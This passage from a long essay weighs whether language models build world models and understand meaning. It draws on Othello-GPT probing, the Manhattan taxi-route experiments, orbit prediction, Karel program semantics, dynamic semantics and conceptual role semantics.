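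Networks learned this method only when training also penalized large weights, and so penalized keeping the memorized sums. Beckmann and Queloz regard the change as a move from rote learning to principled understanding, because a compact rule replaced a long list of facts and also covered new cases.

Beckmann and Queloz do not claim that models understand as people do. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 uses one pathway that estimates the sum at about 92 and others that work out its last digit, then combines them to get 95. Many philosophers think that deep understanding relies on few principles. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people may need few principles because they can hold so little in mind at once, and that a model has no such limit.

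The evidence for the lower tiers is good, at least if "conceptual understanding" means reliably detecting something and using the result. The top tier is more doubtful. The network adds correctly by a general method, but so does a pocket calculator, and the experiment gives no evidence that the network represents why the method works.

### Why the domino stays up

Gupta and Pruthi raise this kind of worry about world models in general. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules for how those states change, and they argue that having one is not enough for human-like understanding. They do not deny that AI models could understand in some other way.

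The first case comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. It involves dominoes that spring back up shortly after falling, so that a chain of them can carry one signal after another. A huge network of these dominoes forms a machine that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, the operator places 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips over the first. Signals run round loops that try out possible divisors. If one divides the number, a chain called the divisor stretch falls. If none does, another chain falls instead.

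In a network of dominoes arranged to test whether a number is prime, one domino never falls when the input is 641. A world model of the dominoes can explain this by the fact that the domino next to it did not fall either. That explanation is correct, as is the same explanation for the next domino back, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

Like the electrician's explanation of the kitchen, the better explanation of the machine applies to other cases. It implies that the divisor stretch will fall for 642 and stay up for 643, and that the same would be true if someone rebuilt the machine out of water pipes. So a perfect record of the dominoes can leave out why they behave as they do. But the case gives no reason to deny that someone with the record knows what is happening to the dominoes.

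The domino machine is also a problem for Beckmann and Queloz's account. It runs a general procedure that replaces an endless list of primes and handles numbers that nobody has tried. If a system has principled understanding whenever it implements a rule that gives the right outputs for a whole class of inputs, then the dominoes understand primality. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that a designer put the rule into the dominoes, while the adding network discovered its own during training, and that principled understanding, their top tier, builds on lower tiers that the dominoes lack. These differences are real, but how a system acquired a rule seems to matter less than what it can do with it. The electrician can say when the explanation applies and what would follow if the circuit were different, and neither the dominoes nor the adding network can do anything similar.

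### Checking a proof, and understanding Bohr

Gupta and Pruthi's second case is mathematical proof. A world model of a proof would represent it as a series of states, each of which follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Such a model is enough to check the proof. But the mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people also want to know why the steps come in that order before they say they understand the proof.

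A famous example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (641, for instance, is 25² + 4²). For such a prime *p*, Zagier gives a rule that pairs off the triples of positive whole numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) with *x*² + 4*yz* = *p* and leaves exactly one over, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping *y* and *z* also pairs off the triples, and because their number is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. That triple has *y* = *z*, so *p* = *x*² + (2*y*)², a sum of two squares.

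For *p* = 13, the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The swap pairs the first two and leaves (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 2².

Anyone patient can check that Zagier's rule works, yet many mathematicians who have done so say they do not understand the proof, and the rule seems unmotivated. Gupta and Pruthi, drawing on the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, list things that someone who understands a proof can do, such as picking out the key step, explaining why a construction was a natural one to try and outlining the overall strategy. A record of which line follows from which does not give a reader any of these abilities.

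That seems right, but Avigad's list consists of abilities, and we can test a language model for them by asking it questions. Current chatbots can outline a strategy and say which step matters, often quite well. The case shows that these abilities require more than a record of the steps, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has what else is required.

The last case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons stay in certain orbits and give off light when they jump to an inner one. Someone could picture this accurately and still find it arbitrary. Bohr introduced the jumps because heated elements give off light only at certain sharp frequencies, whereas the physics of the time predicted a continuous spread. Karl Popper held that one understands a theory only if one knows the problem it was meant to solve.

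The Bohr case is the weakest of the three, because it changes what is to be understood from the electrons to Bohr's theory. A world model of an atom should represent electrons, but it need not represent the difficulties physicists faced in 1913. It is also hard to see why a language model in particular would lack knowledge of those difficulties, since accounts of Bohr's theory nearly always begin with the spectral lines.

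### Could richer states help?

Defenders of world models can reply that the states need not be limited to the positions of dominoes. A world model could include the state *641 is prime* and connect it to the dominoes, and a model of the atom could include the spectral lines. Gupta and Pruthi answer that the thesis then risks becoming impossible to refute, because if states can encode anything, a defender can respond to every failure by adding another state. They also call the reply circular, because it amounts to claiming only that world models capture understanding once someone has put the understanding into the states.

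The first answer works against a defender who adds states after each failure, but not against one who says beforehand which states a network has, because researchers can test that claim just as they tested claims about Othello boards. They could probe a network trained on the dominoes for a pattern that marks prime inputs, then reverse that pattern while the input is 641. If the network represents primality and uses it, it should then predict that the divisor stretch will fall. If researchers found no such pattern, or if reversing it changed nothing, that would be evidence against the claim.

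The charge of circularity is stronger, because a pattern for "prime" would explain nothing if the network never used it. But Gupta and Pruthi's own definition of a world model includes the rules by which states change, and "the divisor stretch stays up if the input is prime" is such a rule, about something larger than a single domino. A network that used it would have at least part of what the electrician has.

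The domino case shows that tracking a system at one scale does not guarantee understanding it at another, so a model that tracks the board does not necessarily understand the game. The case does not show that world models are the wrong place to look for understanding. So far, researchers have mostly looked inside models for simple states rather than explanations.

### A bag of heuristics

A network might also have a world model of the right kind that is patchy or inconsistent. The first evidence for this came from Othello-GPT. Beckmann and Queloz describe a preliminary analysis from 2024, which suggests that the network computes the state of the board from many local rules. One rule applies when a disc has just landed on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks squares in that row as the opponent's, but it does not carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Other parts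 of the network respond mainly to how late it is in the game, and raise the probability of moves that tend to become legal near the end, such as those on the edges.

The network's record of the board could be accurate even though it comes from local rules, which people often call a "bag of heuristics" and contrast with a real world model. The network has only eight layers in which to process up to sixty moves, so it could hardly replay the game one move at a time as a person would. A separate test is needed to tell whether the local rules produce a consistent record.

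### Streets that do not exist

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first explain why counting legal moves is not enough. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each a thousand discs high, in which play goes on until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game would make a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

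Their test has two parts, based on a theorem about machines with a finite number of states. The first, compression, requires a model to allow the same continuations after two different histories that lead to the same situation. The second, distinction, requires that when two histories lead to different situations, the model recognize continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, with start and end points based on taxi records. Some networks saw only shortest routes, others saw shortest routes adjusted for imagined traffic, and others saw random routes. All of them predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and a probe could identify the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. They also tested the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues' original experiment. They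 then forced detours by replacing some of a network's moves with other legal ones, and counted how many routes or games remained valid to the end.

| Network and training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% random detours | Valid, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Manhattan, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
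| Manhattan, random wanderings | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The map reconstructed from the directions given by the network trained on random walks contained streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. A map reconstructed from correct directions, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

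The compression scoring is strict, since a single mismatch among thirty sampled continuations counts as a failure. The detour results are harder to dismiss, because a driver who knows Manhattan can get around a closed road, but the networks trained on sensible routes mostly failed when they had to take several detours.

In the bottom row of the table, a network that researchers describe as a bag of heuristics passes both parts of the test almost perfectly, so local rules can add up to a consistent model of the board. Success seems to depend on the variety of the training data. Random games and random routes include strange situations that championship games and shortest routes leave out. Human writing is probably closer to the championship games in this respect, although there is vastly more of it.

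Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them alike in only 21% of cases. Qwen 1.5 did best on this measure, at 53%. These models are several generations old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Kepler or Newton?

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits would resemble Kepler or Newton.

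Researchers trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were nearly perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. If the model had been using something like Newton's law, the search should easily have found it. Instead, the search produced nonsensical formulas that differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass.

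They applied the same idea to Othello by giving networks small new tasks that depended only on the board position. A network pretrained on Othello moves was no better at treating identical boards alike than one starting from random weights (0.70 against 0.71), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). It tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same legal moves.

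This result is surprising after the earlier ones, but it is compatible with them. A network can use a record of the board to choose legal moves, yet make little use of it when the task changes. The networks in this experiment also predicted legal moves less reliably than Othello-GPT, and their top prediction was legal only about 90% of the time.

The planetary result depended heavily on how the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the earlier experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not have found a law that depends on distance.

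Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit and instead formed internal representations of forces.

So predicting well did not by itself lead the network to the deeper explanation, but the same kind of network reached it under the right constraints. The researchers chose those constraints knowing the answer. One of them, that the next position depends only on the last few, is a large part of what distinguishes Newton's account from Kepler's.

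### Chilling a drink with yesterday

In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), presented at a machine learning conference in April 2026, Lepori, Hu and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary knowledge of the world than orbits and board games. They asked whether language models internally distinguish events that are commonplace (chilling a drink with ice), unlikely (with snow), impossible (with fire) and nonsensical (with yesterday).

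The researchers took pairs of sentences that differ only in such a detail, ran each sentence through a model and recorded its internal activity at the full stop as a list of numbers. They subtracted one list in each pair from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. This gave a single direction separating, for example, the unlikely from the impossible. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one lay further along that direction.

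The sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which had already found that the probabilities models assign to them differ between the four categories. Such sentences are about equally common in text in all four categories, so frequency is unlikely to explain the result. In models with at least two billion weights, the new directions sorted sentences from other collections at least as well as the probabilities did, and often much better. They also distinguished between sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, they separated even unlikely events from impossible ones with roughly 85% accuracy.

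The models' internal states also reflected people's uncertainty. In one survey, all participants thought someone could stay awake for five hours, 53% for five days and 5% for five years. A simple formula based on the directions in Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, gave 94%, 67% and 25%. A formula based on sentence probabilities gave about 60% for all three.

The evidence that models use these directions is preliminary. When Lepori and colleagues added them to the activity of a smaller Gemma model, its continuations became stranger. With no direction added, the model described someone fixing a car with a screwdriver. Adding the "unlikely" direction changed the tool to a rubber band, and adding the "nonsensical" direction changed it to a smile. However, many other continuations did not fit the category of the direction added.

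These results concern what can happen in the world generally, not only what happens in one story. But they don't show that the models understand why some things are possible and others aren't. A person can know that fire won't chill a drink without knowing what heat is, and a model could learn a great deal about what is possible from the kinds of things people describe as happening. The study makes a sharper test feasible. Lepori and colleagues suggest that researchers could write sentences that break particular laws of physics and check which of them a model represents as impossible.

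### Trying things out in advance

Some researchers reserve the term "world model" for something that can run on its own. In a passage that Gupta and Pruthi quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the mental models behind human understanding as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work". A system that only updates a record of the board as moves arrive does not meet this standard. Simulation makes planning possible because it lets a player consider a move that nobody has made, work out the resulting board and the likely reply, and then decide whether to make the move.

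The clearest internal evidence of planning comes from a chess engine. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. Leela is a transformer, the same broad type of network as current language models, but it learned from chess, not text. For language models, Beckmann and Queloz mention mechanisms in Claude 3.5 that plan the structure of a poem, though the thing being planned is a text.

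The evidence about simulations of a described world is mostly behavioural. *From Word to World* (2025) proposes a good way to measure how faithful such a simulation is. The researchers train a language model to stand in for a text-based environment, such as a virtual house, and let a second program solve tasks there. They then replay the same actions in the original environment. If a plan that worked in the simulation also works in the original, the simulation was accurate about the things the plan depended on.

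*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined classical planning problems, in which a short list of rules specifies exactly when each action is possible and what it changes. Earlier work had found that pretrained language models were poor at predicting either of these. After further training on carefully chosen examples, models partly recovered the rules. According to the paper, a model's internal representations may still disagree with its predictions, so neither can safely be inferred from the other.

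*World Agent* (2026) gave eight models the longer task of keeping a simulated world running as events unfolded and their consequences built up. The models' scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world. Every model did worst at checking whether one event had caused another, which is the part of the task closest to understanding why events happen.

A language model can also simulate in writing, by setting out the steps of a plan and reading them back before it answers. This may be good enough for planning. Whether the whole system can simulate then depends less on what the network holds internally, much as a person with pencil and paper can do sums they couldn't do in their head.

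### How far each grade has support

The evidence that language models know the state of a situation is strong when the situation is small and well defined. A network that has an accurate record of a game board and acts on it probably knows the position, provided that knowing doesn't require consciousness or a life outside the game. The evidence is weaker for longer stories, because models retrieve facts when they need them and sometimes retrieve the wrong ones.

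The models' predictions are excellent on familiar tasks but much less reliable on altered ones. The taxi networks are the best warning, because they had this weakness even though every ordinary measure suggested that they had learned Manhattan's street layout. The random-game network is the best reason to think that the problem comes from training rather than from a limit in principle.

There is still little internal evidence that models understand why things happen. The adding network contains a general rule, the orbit network learned forces once it was given help, and larger models can to some extent distinguish impossible events from possible ones. None of these comes close to the electrician's ability to use one explanation to answer many different questions. Current chatbots can often do this in conversation, and that should count as evidence. But a good explanation in a chatbot's answer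 might come from an explanation in its training text, and experiments have not yet found the internal states that would show whether it does.

The same findings carry different weight as evidence that a model understands a language. An internalist who requires only that a model represent the situation a sentence describes should count them as real, if incomplete, support. A referentialist can accept that models match some sentences with situations described to them, but will want to know whether they can do the same for situations that have not been described. A pragmatist can learn from the taxi networks that fluent performance can be a poor predictor of what happens after a detour, and should look at how models handle more unusual conversations before deciding whether they understand.

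## Does tracking a situation supply the meanings of words?

Somebody could accept that a network tracks what is in a chest and still deny that its words mean anything, since a record of the chest's contents has no obvious connection to the meaning of "chest". The best reason for connecting them comes from dynamic semantics, a family of theories that linguists and philosophers have developed since the early 1980s.

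### Sentences that change a record

On an older and still common view, to know what a sentence means is to know what would make it true. In dynamic semantics, the meaning of a sentence is instead how it changes the information of someone who accepts it. The theory represents that information as an information state, the set of all situations compatible with everything said so far.

Suppose that only a key and an apple matter, and that each is either in the chest or not. A pair of numbers can then represent each of the four possible situations, with the key first and the apple second, where 1 means "in the chest" and 0 means "not in the chest". Before anyone speaks, the information state contains all four: (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

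Suppose someone says, "The only thing in the chest is the key." This leaves one possible situation, (1, 0), and rules out an apple in the chest without mentioning apples. If the next sentence is "You pick up the key," the situation becomes (0, 0), in which the chest is empty, although neither sentence states this.

The meaning of each sentence is a rule that applies to any information state *s*:

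"The only thing in the chest is the key": *s* becomes {(*k*, *a*) in *s* : *k* = 1 and *a* = 0}

"You pick up the key": *s* becomes {(0, *a*) : (*k*, *a*) in *s*}

The rule for the chest sentence throws situations out, and the rule for picking up the key alters them. If a listener hears "You pick up the key" at the very start, (0, 1) and (0, 0) remain, so the listener knows that the key is out of the chest but nothing about the apple. If "The only thing in the chest is the key" comes next, no situation is left at all, which is how the theory represents a contradiction. (A fuller version would add that you can only pick up a key within reach.)

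Li, Nye and Andreas based their experiments with beakers and chests on this theory, to test whether language models represent information states. They concluded that training on text gives a network models of meaning in what they call a "narrow sense". The network keeps a record of a set of entities. A researcher can look up or edit facts about each entity, and the record changes when the text reports an event. This is roughly what linguists require of the simplest kind of information state. So if the meaning of a sentence is a change to an information state, a network that holds such states and changes them correctly is working with sentence meanings as well as patterns of words.

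### How narrow the sense is

The situations in these experiments are very simple. In Alchemy, the text always specifies what is in every beaker, so the information state never contains more than one situation. TextWorld leaves some facts open, but the probe can only label each basic fact as true, false or unknown, which leaves out part of what an information state contains.

Suppose a text says that either the key or the apple is in the chest, but not both. Two situations remain, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The key's location and the apple's are both labeled unknown, as they would be for a listener who had heard nothing. But a listener who has heard the sentence and then finds the key in the chest can infer that the apple is somewhere else. We could not tell from a probe for basic facts whether a network had kept the link between the two locations.

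Li, Nye and Andreas also point out that their texts contain no interesting quantification, the sort of thing words like "every" and "most" express. One of the main uses of dynamic semantics is to explain how such words work across several sentences, so the experiments leave much of the theory untested.

A probe recovers the state that a text leads to, whereas the meaning of a sentence is a rule for getting from any state to the next. A network that reached the right state from many starting points, with many different sentences, would in effect have the rule. The networks in the beaker experiments did this only approximately.

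In a later study, the large models that Tang and colleagues tested often removed the hat from Box 3 when the instruction was to remove it from Box 0. They had applied something like the rule for "remove the hat" and ignored "from Box 0". Dynamic semantics lets us identify which part of the sentence's meaning these models got wrong.

The same models gather facts when they need them instead of updating a record as they read. This matters less than it may seem, because the rules specify what information a listener should have after hearing a text, and a listener who works this out only at the end can still arrive at the right set of situations.

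### Horses and unicorns

A text also has to make clear which things it refers to, and whether it is still referring to the same ones. In *What Do Referential Indices Refer To?* (1968), Karttunen used the term "discourse referent" for something that a text introduces and that a later pronoun or description can refer back to. Karttunen's *Discourse Referents*, best known in its 1976 version, describes a hypothetical device that keeps track of the individuals a text has mentioned and what it has said about them.

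The device has to determine when to open a new entry. "It is black" makes sense after "I have a car" but not after "I don't have a car", because then there is no car for "it" to refer to. "He is tall" can follow "Mary wants to marry a Swede" only if there is a particular Swede she wants to marry. So opening entries correctly depends on the meanings of words like "don't" and "wants".

A reader can keep track of a thing in a text whether or not it exists. In *Fictional Names*, Sainsbury (2021) repeats a pair of examples from Karttunen. In one, Bill sees a horse, and the next sentence adds that "it" had a golden mane. The other replaces the horse with a unicorn. A reader handles both in the same way, by opening an entry at "a horse" or "a unicorn" and linking "it" to that entry. The fact that unicorns don't exist matters only when someone asks whether the report is true. Karttunen therefore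 held that coreference, in which two expressions stand for the same thing, "can be studied independently of any general theory of extra-linguistic reference".

The term "discourse referent" is somewhat misleading, as Sainsbury notes, because it stands for a representation and not for anything the text refers to. People use such representations all the time without assuming that what they represent exists. A detective may wonder whether a business rival committed the crime, how the rival would have got in and whether he had a motive, and then find that there was no rival.

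Names work in a similar way. According to Kamp (2022), *Sharing real and fictional reference*, each person who uses a name has an internal representation of its bearer, and a hearer links their own representation to the speaker's. The network of linked representations grows as the name spreads. Kamp holds that most of this also applies to fictional names, and that the main difference is how the name originates.

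The drink stories from 2025 gave some evidence that language models have something like discourse referents, since the models use internal numbers for people, containers and drinks to keep the characters apart and match later mentions to earlier ones. Following coreference is a large part of using "she" or "the cup" correctly, so the finding bears on meaning. It does not bear on reference to actual things, because the people in these stories are invented and the numbering would work the same way if they were real.

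The independence also helps a defender of language models. Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut, and they treat this as a sign that it has not learned what the word means. But readers can understand "A man came into the bar. He ordered a martini" without being able to pick the man out of a crowd, so understanding a pronoun does not require this ability. It might still be reasonable to require it for a common noun like "martini", since readers who understand the story generally know what a martini is.

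Karttunen's examples suggest a harder test for the numbering mechanism. A crude version would number every noun, including "car" in "I don't have a car". Researchers could check whether a model given this sentence treats the car as something a later "it" can refer to.

### A robot whose instructions change meaning

Programming languages allow a cleaner test than English because an instruction's effect on the machine's state fixes its meaning exactly. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Their version has an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers, and five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It has no loops or conditions, so a program is just a list of instructions.

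In computer science, a trace is the series of states a program passes through from a given starting grid. On one standard definition, a program's meaning is the collection of all its traces. This closely resembles the case of the key and the apple, because each instruction is a rule for getting from one state to the next.

Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Before each program they put five pairs of grids, written out square by square, with each pair showing a grid before and after the program ran. They trained a network with 350 million weights from scratch to predict this text, which never showed the grid partway through a program.

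For the first half of training, the network's output was mostly nonsense, and at one point it produced nine instructions to pick up a marker for every request. Its programs then became much more varied, but only about a quarter of them worked, meaning that they were right for all five pairs of grids. In the last quarter of training, the variety hardly changed, but the share of working programs rose to 92.4%.

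While the network wrote each program, Jin and Rinard recorded its internal activity after every instruction. They trained probes to read which way the robot was facing at that point, how far it was from its starting square and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. The best probe averaged 82.3% accuracy across these facts. Over the second half of training, the probes' accuracy and the share of programs that worked rose closely together.

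A probe that does well might itself have learned what the instructions mean. If the network's activity contained only a list of the instructions so far, a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the robot's position from the list. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, reran the programs the network had already written, and trained new probes to read the new positions from the *original* activity. If the network kept only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones, because the list is the same and only the meanings have changed.

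In one version they swapped left and right. In another they changed what every instruction did, so that "move" turned the robot left, "turn right" moved it forward, and so on.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Every meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One extra layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two extra layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The real meanings gave better results every time, which suggests that the network's activity already reflects what the instructions do. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Under the real meanings, the two marker instructions leave the robot where it is and facing the same way. When every meaning changes, all five instructions turn or move it, so its position may be harder to work out from a list of instructions. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but it mostly produces a mirror image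 of the original path. A probe could easily recover that image from a record of the real path, so this version could be expected to show only a small gap.

The timing of the gap is more persuasive. While the network was still producing nonsense, probes did equally well with the real meanings and with left and right swapped. They began to do better with the real meanings as the network learned to write working programs. If the probes supplied all the interpretation, there would be no reason for the gap to appear at that point.

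Jin and Rinard changed the meanings that the probes had to learn but did not edit the network's activity, so they have no direct evidence that the network uses the information the probes read. The Othello experiments are stronger in this respect. Jin and Rinard also found that the best probe could predict the robot's state two instructions ahead with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the state would not change. They describe this as a sign of what the network intends to write, but a margin of 1.7 percentage points is weak support for that claim.

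### From Karel to English

The Karel network is a counterexample to the idea that a system trained only to predict text can learn nothing but surface patterns. Bender and Koller allowed that a machine might learn meanings from programs paired with tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to interpret the tests, which nobody had done for this network.

The Karel model's training text was unusual, however, because every program came with a complete picture of the grid before and after. Some English texts, such as recipes and transcripts of games, offer something similar, but most writers leave out nearly everything about a scene that readers can fill in. Jin and Rinard mention a 2021 proof by Merrill and colleagues that text alone cannot determine the meanings of some programs, under strong assumptions that the Karel experiment does not satisfy. Whether English is more like Karel or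 those programs is an open question, and the answer probably varies from word to word.

Another difference is that the grid in Karel is itself text, with one symbol for each square. Once the network has connected "turn right" with changes in those symbols, there is nothing else for the instruction to be about. A coconut is a physical object, so a network could track every way "coconut" changes a described scene and still have no connection to coconuts.

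The result applies best to sentences that resemble instructions, like "Put the key in the chest", and less well to "Justice is slow", which doesn't describe moving anything.

### Meaning from the inside

Dynamic semantics assumes that the situations in an information state involve keys and chests. It doesn't explain why a pattern of activity in a network would be about keys rather than coins. Conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning lies in its links to other concepts, offers an explanation. The philosopher Ned Block set out a well-known version in 1986.

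*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) applies the view to language models. Its main example is the postage stamp. People can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and stamps made of scent for a postal service run by ants. Nobody learned the word from examples like these. What they have in common is roughly that you pay for one and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. The concept depends on payment, letters and delivery, and changes when one of those does. For example, once people could pay by credit card, everyone knew they could buy stamps that way.

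Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference cannot determine the concept, since nobody has considered all the possible stamps. This goes a little too far, because a word can apply to things its users have never thought of. Someone who explains meaning by reference can say that "stamp" applied to glass stamps all along. Still, the example shows that familiarity with samples is not enough to explain what people know when they know the word. Similarly, most people who have learned that force equals mass times acceleration could not say what mass ultimately is, yet the equation means something to them.

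If meaning comes from links between a network's internal states, Piantadosi and Hill say, one has to examine those links to learn which meanings it has, because its design and training data don't show this. Probing and intervention are then the right kind of evidence, which they would not be if meaning depended on reference alone. Piantadosi and Hill cite the beaker and chest experiments, along with several findings about individual words. For example, networks trained on text arrange colour words in a pattern that matches how the colours look to people, and researchers have translated between languages by lining up two networks' representations of words, without starting from a dictionary.

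They also explain that text should contain the relevant links because people used their concepts when they wrote it. The moon's movements carry information about gravity because gravity produced them. Similarly, a learner may be able to infer the concepts behind a text from the text itself.

The chest experiments reveal part of such a web. In TextWorld, the probes tested for facts such as whether a thing is edible and whether a key matches a door, so the networks' records distinguished keys from apples by more than their location. These distinctions are a real but very small part of the role of "key", since people also connect keys with landlords, pockets and being locked out.

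### If everything is connected

Any theory that explains meaning by links needs a rule for which links count. If they all count, changing one link changes every meaning in the network, a consequence that philosophers call holism. Two people who disagree about the price of stamps would then mean slightly different things by "stamp", and each further round of training would change the meaning of every word a chatbot uses.

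Piantadosi and Hill accept that meanings shift and treat sameness of meaning as a matter of degree. When chemists discovered that water is H₂O, they added to a concept that already meant something. A model without sensory input may likewise have a thinner concept of water than a person has, and that concept can gradually become richer.

This reply is sensible, and it changes the question from whether language models' words mean what ours do to how closely their meanings match ours. But measuring the match requires knowing which of the model's concepts to compare with which of ours. Studies that line up one network's representations with another's are a first step toward this.

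A more serious objection is that a web of links might leave open what would make a sentence true. With Karel's turns, for example, we could swap left and right everywhere, including in every description of the grid, and all the links between them would stay the same. A left turn would still undo a right turn, and four turns in the same direction would still leave the robot facing the way it began, so the links alone don't settle which of the two is left. Putnam's Twin Earth story makes a related point about words like "water".

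Millière and Buckner report that Block himself wondered whether conceptual role is a kind of content or only one of the things that determine content. One response is to extend conceptual role to include perception and action. A person's concept of left is connected to things seen on the left and to movements of the left hand, and these connections would determine the concept's content. Block's original version included sensory inputs and behaviour, but Millière and Buckner observe that language models don't have these in any straightforward sense.

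Piantadosi and Hill count reference as one aspect of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. They would say that a model without reference still has the rest of the role. This view works well for "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", but less well for "left" and "coconut", where reference is most of what people want from the word.

Another reply denies that there is a gap between form and meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) argues that even a machine that only shuffles symbols has to identify each one and its position, and that this already involves a minimum of semantic content. If so, the machine never handles pure form, and richer meanings can build on that minimum. But a coin-sorting machine also identifies coins and puts them in the right places, and it doesn't know what they will buy. Havlík's argument may show that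 form and meaning are not sharply separate at the most basic level, but it doesn't supply a truth condition for any sentence.

Information states help somewhat. A network that tracks a story can represent some situations that fit "The chest is empty" and others that don't, which gives the sentence a truth condition *in that story*. For a sentence about the actual world, something must also connect the represented situation to the actual one, and the network's internal links don't do that by themselves.

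### Would word statistics be enough?

The philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus thinks these internal links are probably not links between meanings. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), she proposes the Functioning Criterion, under which a system understands meanings only if the contents of its states causally explain how it works and what it does. It isn't enough for the states to carry information about meanings, because they would do that merely by correlating with them.

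Titus argues that language models probably fail this requirement because there is a simpler explanation for the sensible text they produce, which Titus calls the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words meaningfully and systematically, so where words occur in text correlates strongly with what they mean. A model sensitive only to where words occur will therefore produce sensible text.

The best illustration is a psychology experiment about a woman named Linda. People told that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found the same preference in older systems that represent each word by a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's tend to appear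 near the word "feminist", which is enough to produce the preference. We don't need to suppose that the system represents what it is to be a feminist.

One could object to Titus that meaning is nothing more than such patterns of occurrence. Titus replies that this would misdescribe people. Someone who notices that tables and chairs tend to go together is responding to the objects themselves, whereas a system trained on text is responding to the words "table" and "chair".

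Titus takes more seriously the suggestion that networks become sensitive to meanings as they learn to predict. Titus accepts that interventions on a network's internal states could test this, but adds that an explanation in terms of meanings must work better than one that mentions only word statistics. Titus examines a network called BERT, which researchers had trained further on sentences labelled for their logical relations. Because of this extra training, even if BERT had passed the test, the result would not show that learning to predict text is enough to make a network sensitive to meanings.

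That demand is fair, and some of the experiments nearly meet it. The beaker splice and the edits to impossible Othello boards both put a network into a state that no text had produced, and its output still mostly fitted the new situation. Either result is hard to predict from facts about which words or moves tend to occur together, unless those facts are so abstract that they amount to a description of the beakers or the board, in which case the Statistical Hypothesis is no longer the simpler explanation.

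On the other hand, the hat's disappearance from Box 3 is what Titus would expect if the model is only marking a word to avoid, and the beaker splice can be read similarly. Since one explanation need not cover every task, Titus's diagnosis may well apply to some of what large models do with stories but not to what small networks do with boards.

Experiments of this kind can't settle the whole disagreement. Titus finds it plausible that a representation which means *dog* must stand in some relation to dogs, and no discovery about a network's internal links could establish that relation. Piantadosi and Hill don't think meaning generally requires such a relation. They could agree with Titus about every mechanism in the network and still disagree about whether its words have meanings.

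### What a passage means and what a word means

The evidence that language models track situations mostly concerns whole passages. After a network processes a few sentences about a chest, its activity reflects the situation they jointly describe. But a word's meaning is what it contributes to any sentence it appears in, and a network could represent the whole situation correctly without having learned what each word contributes.

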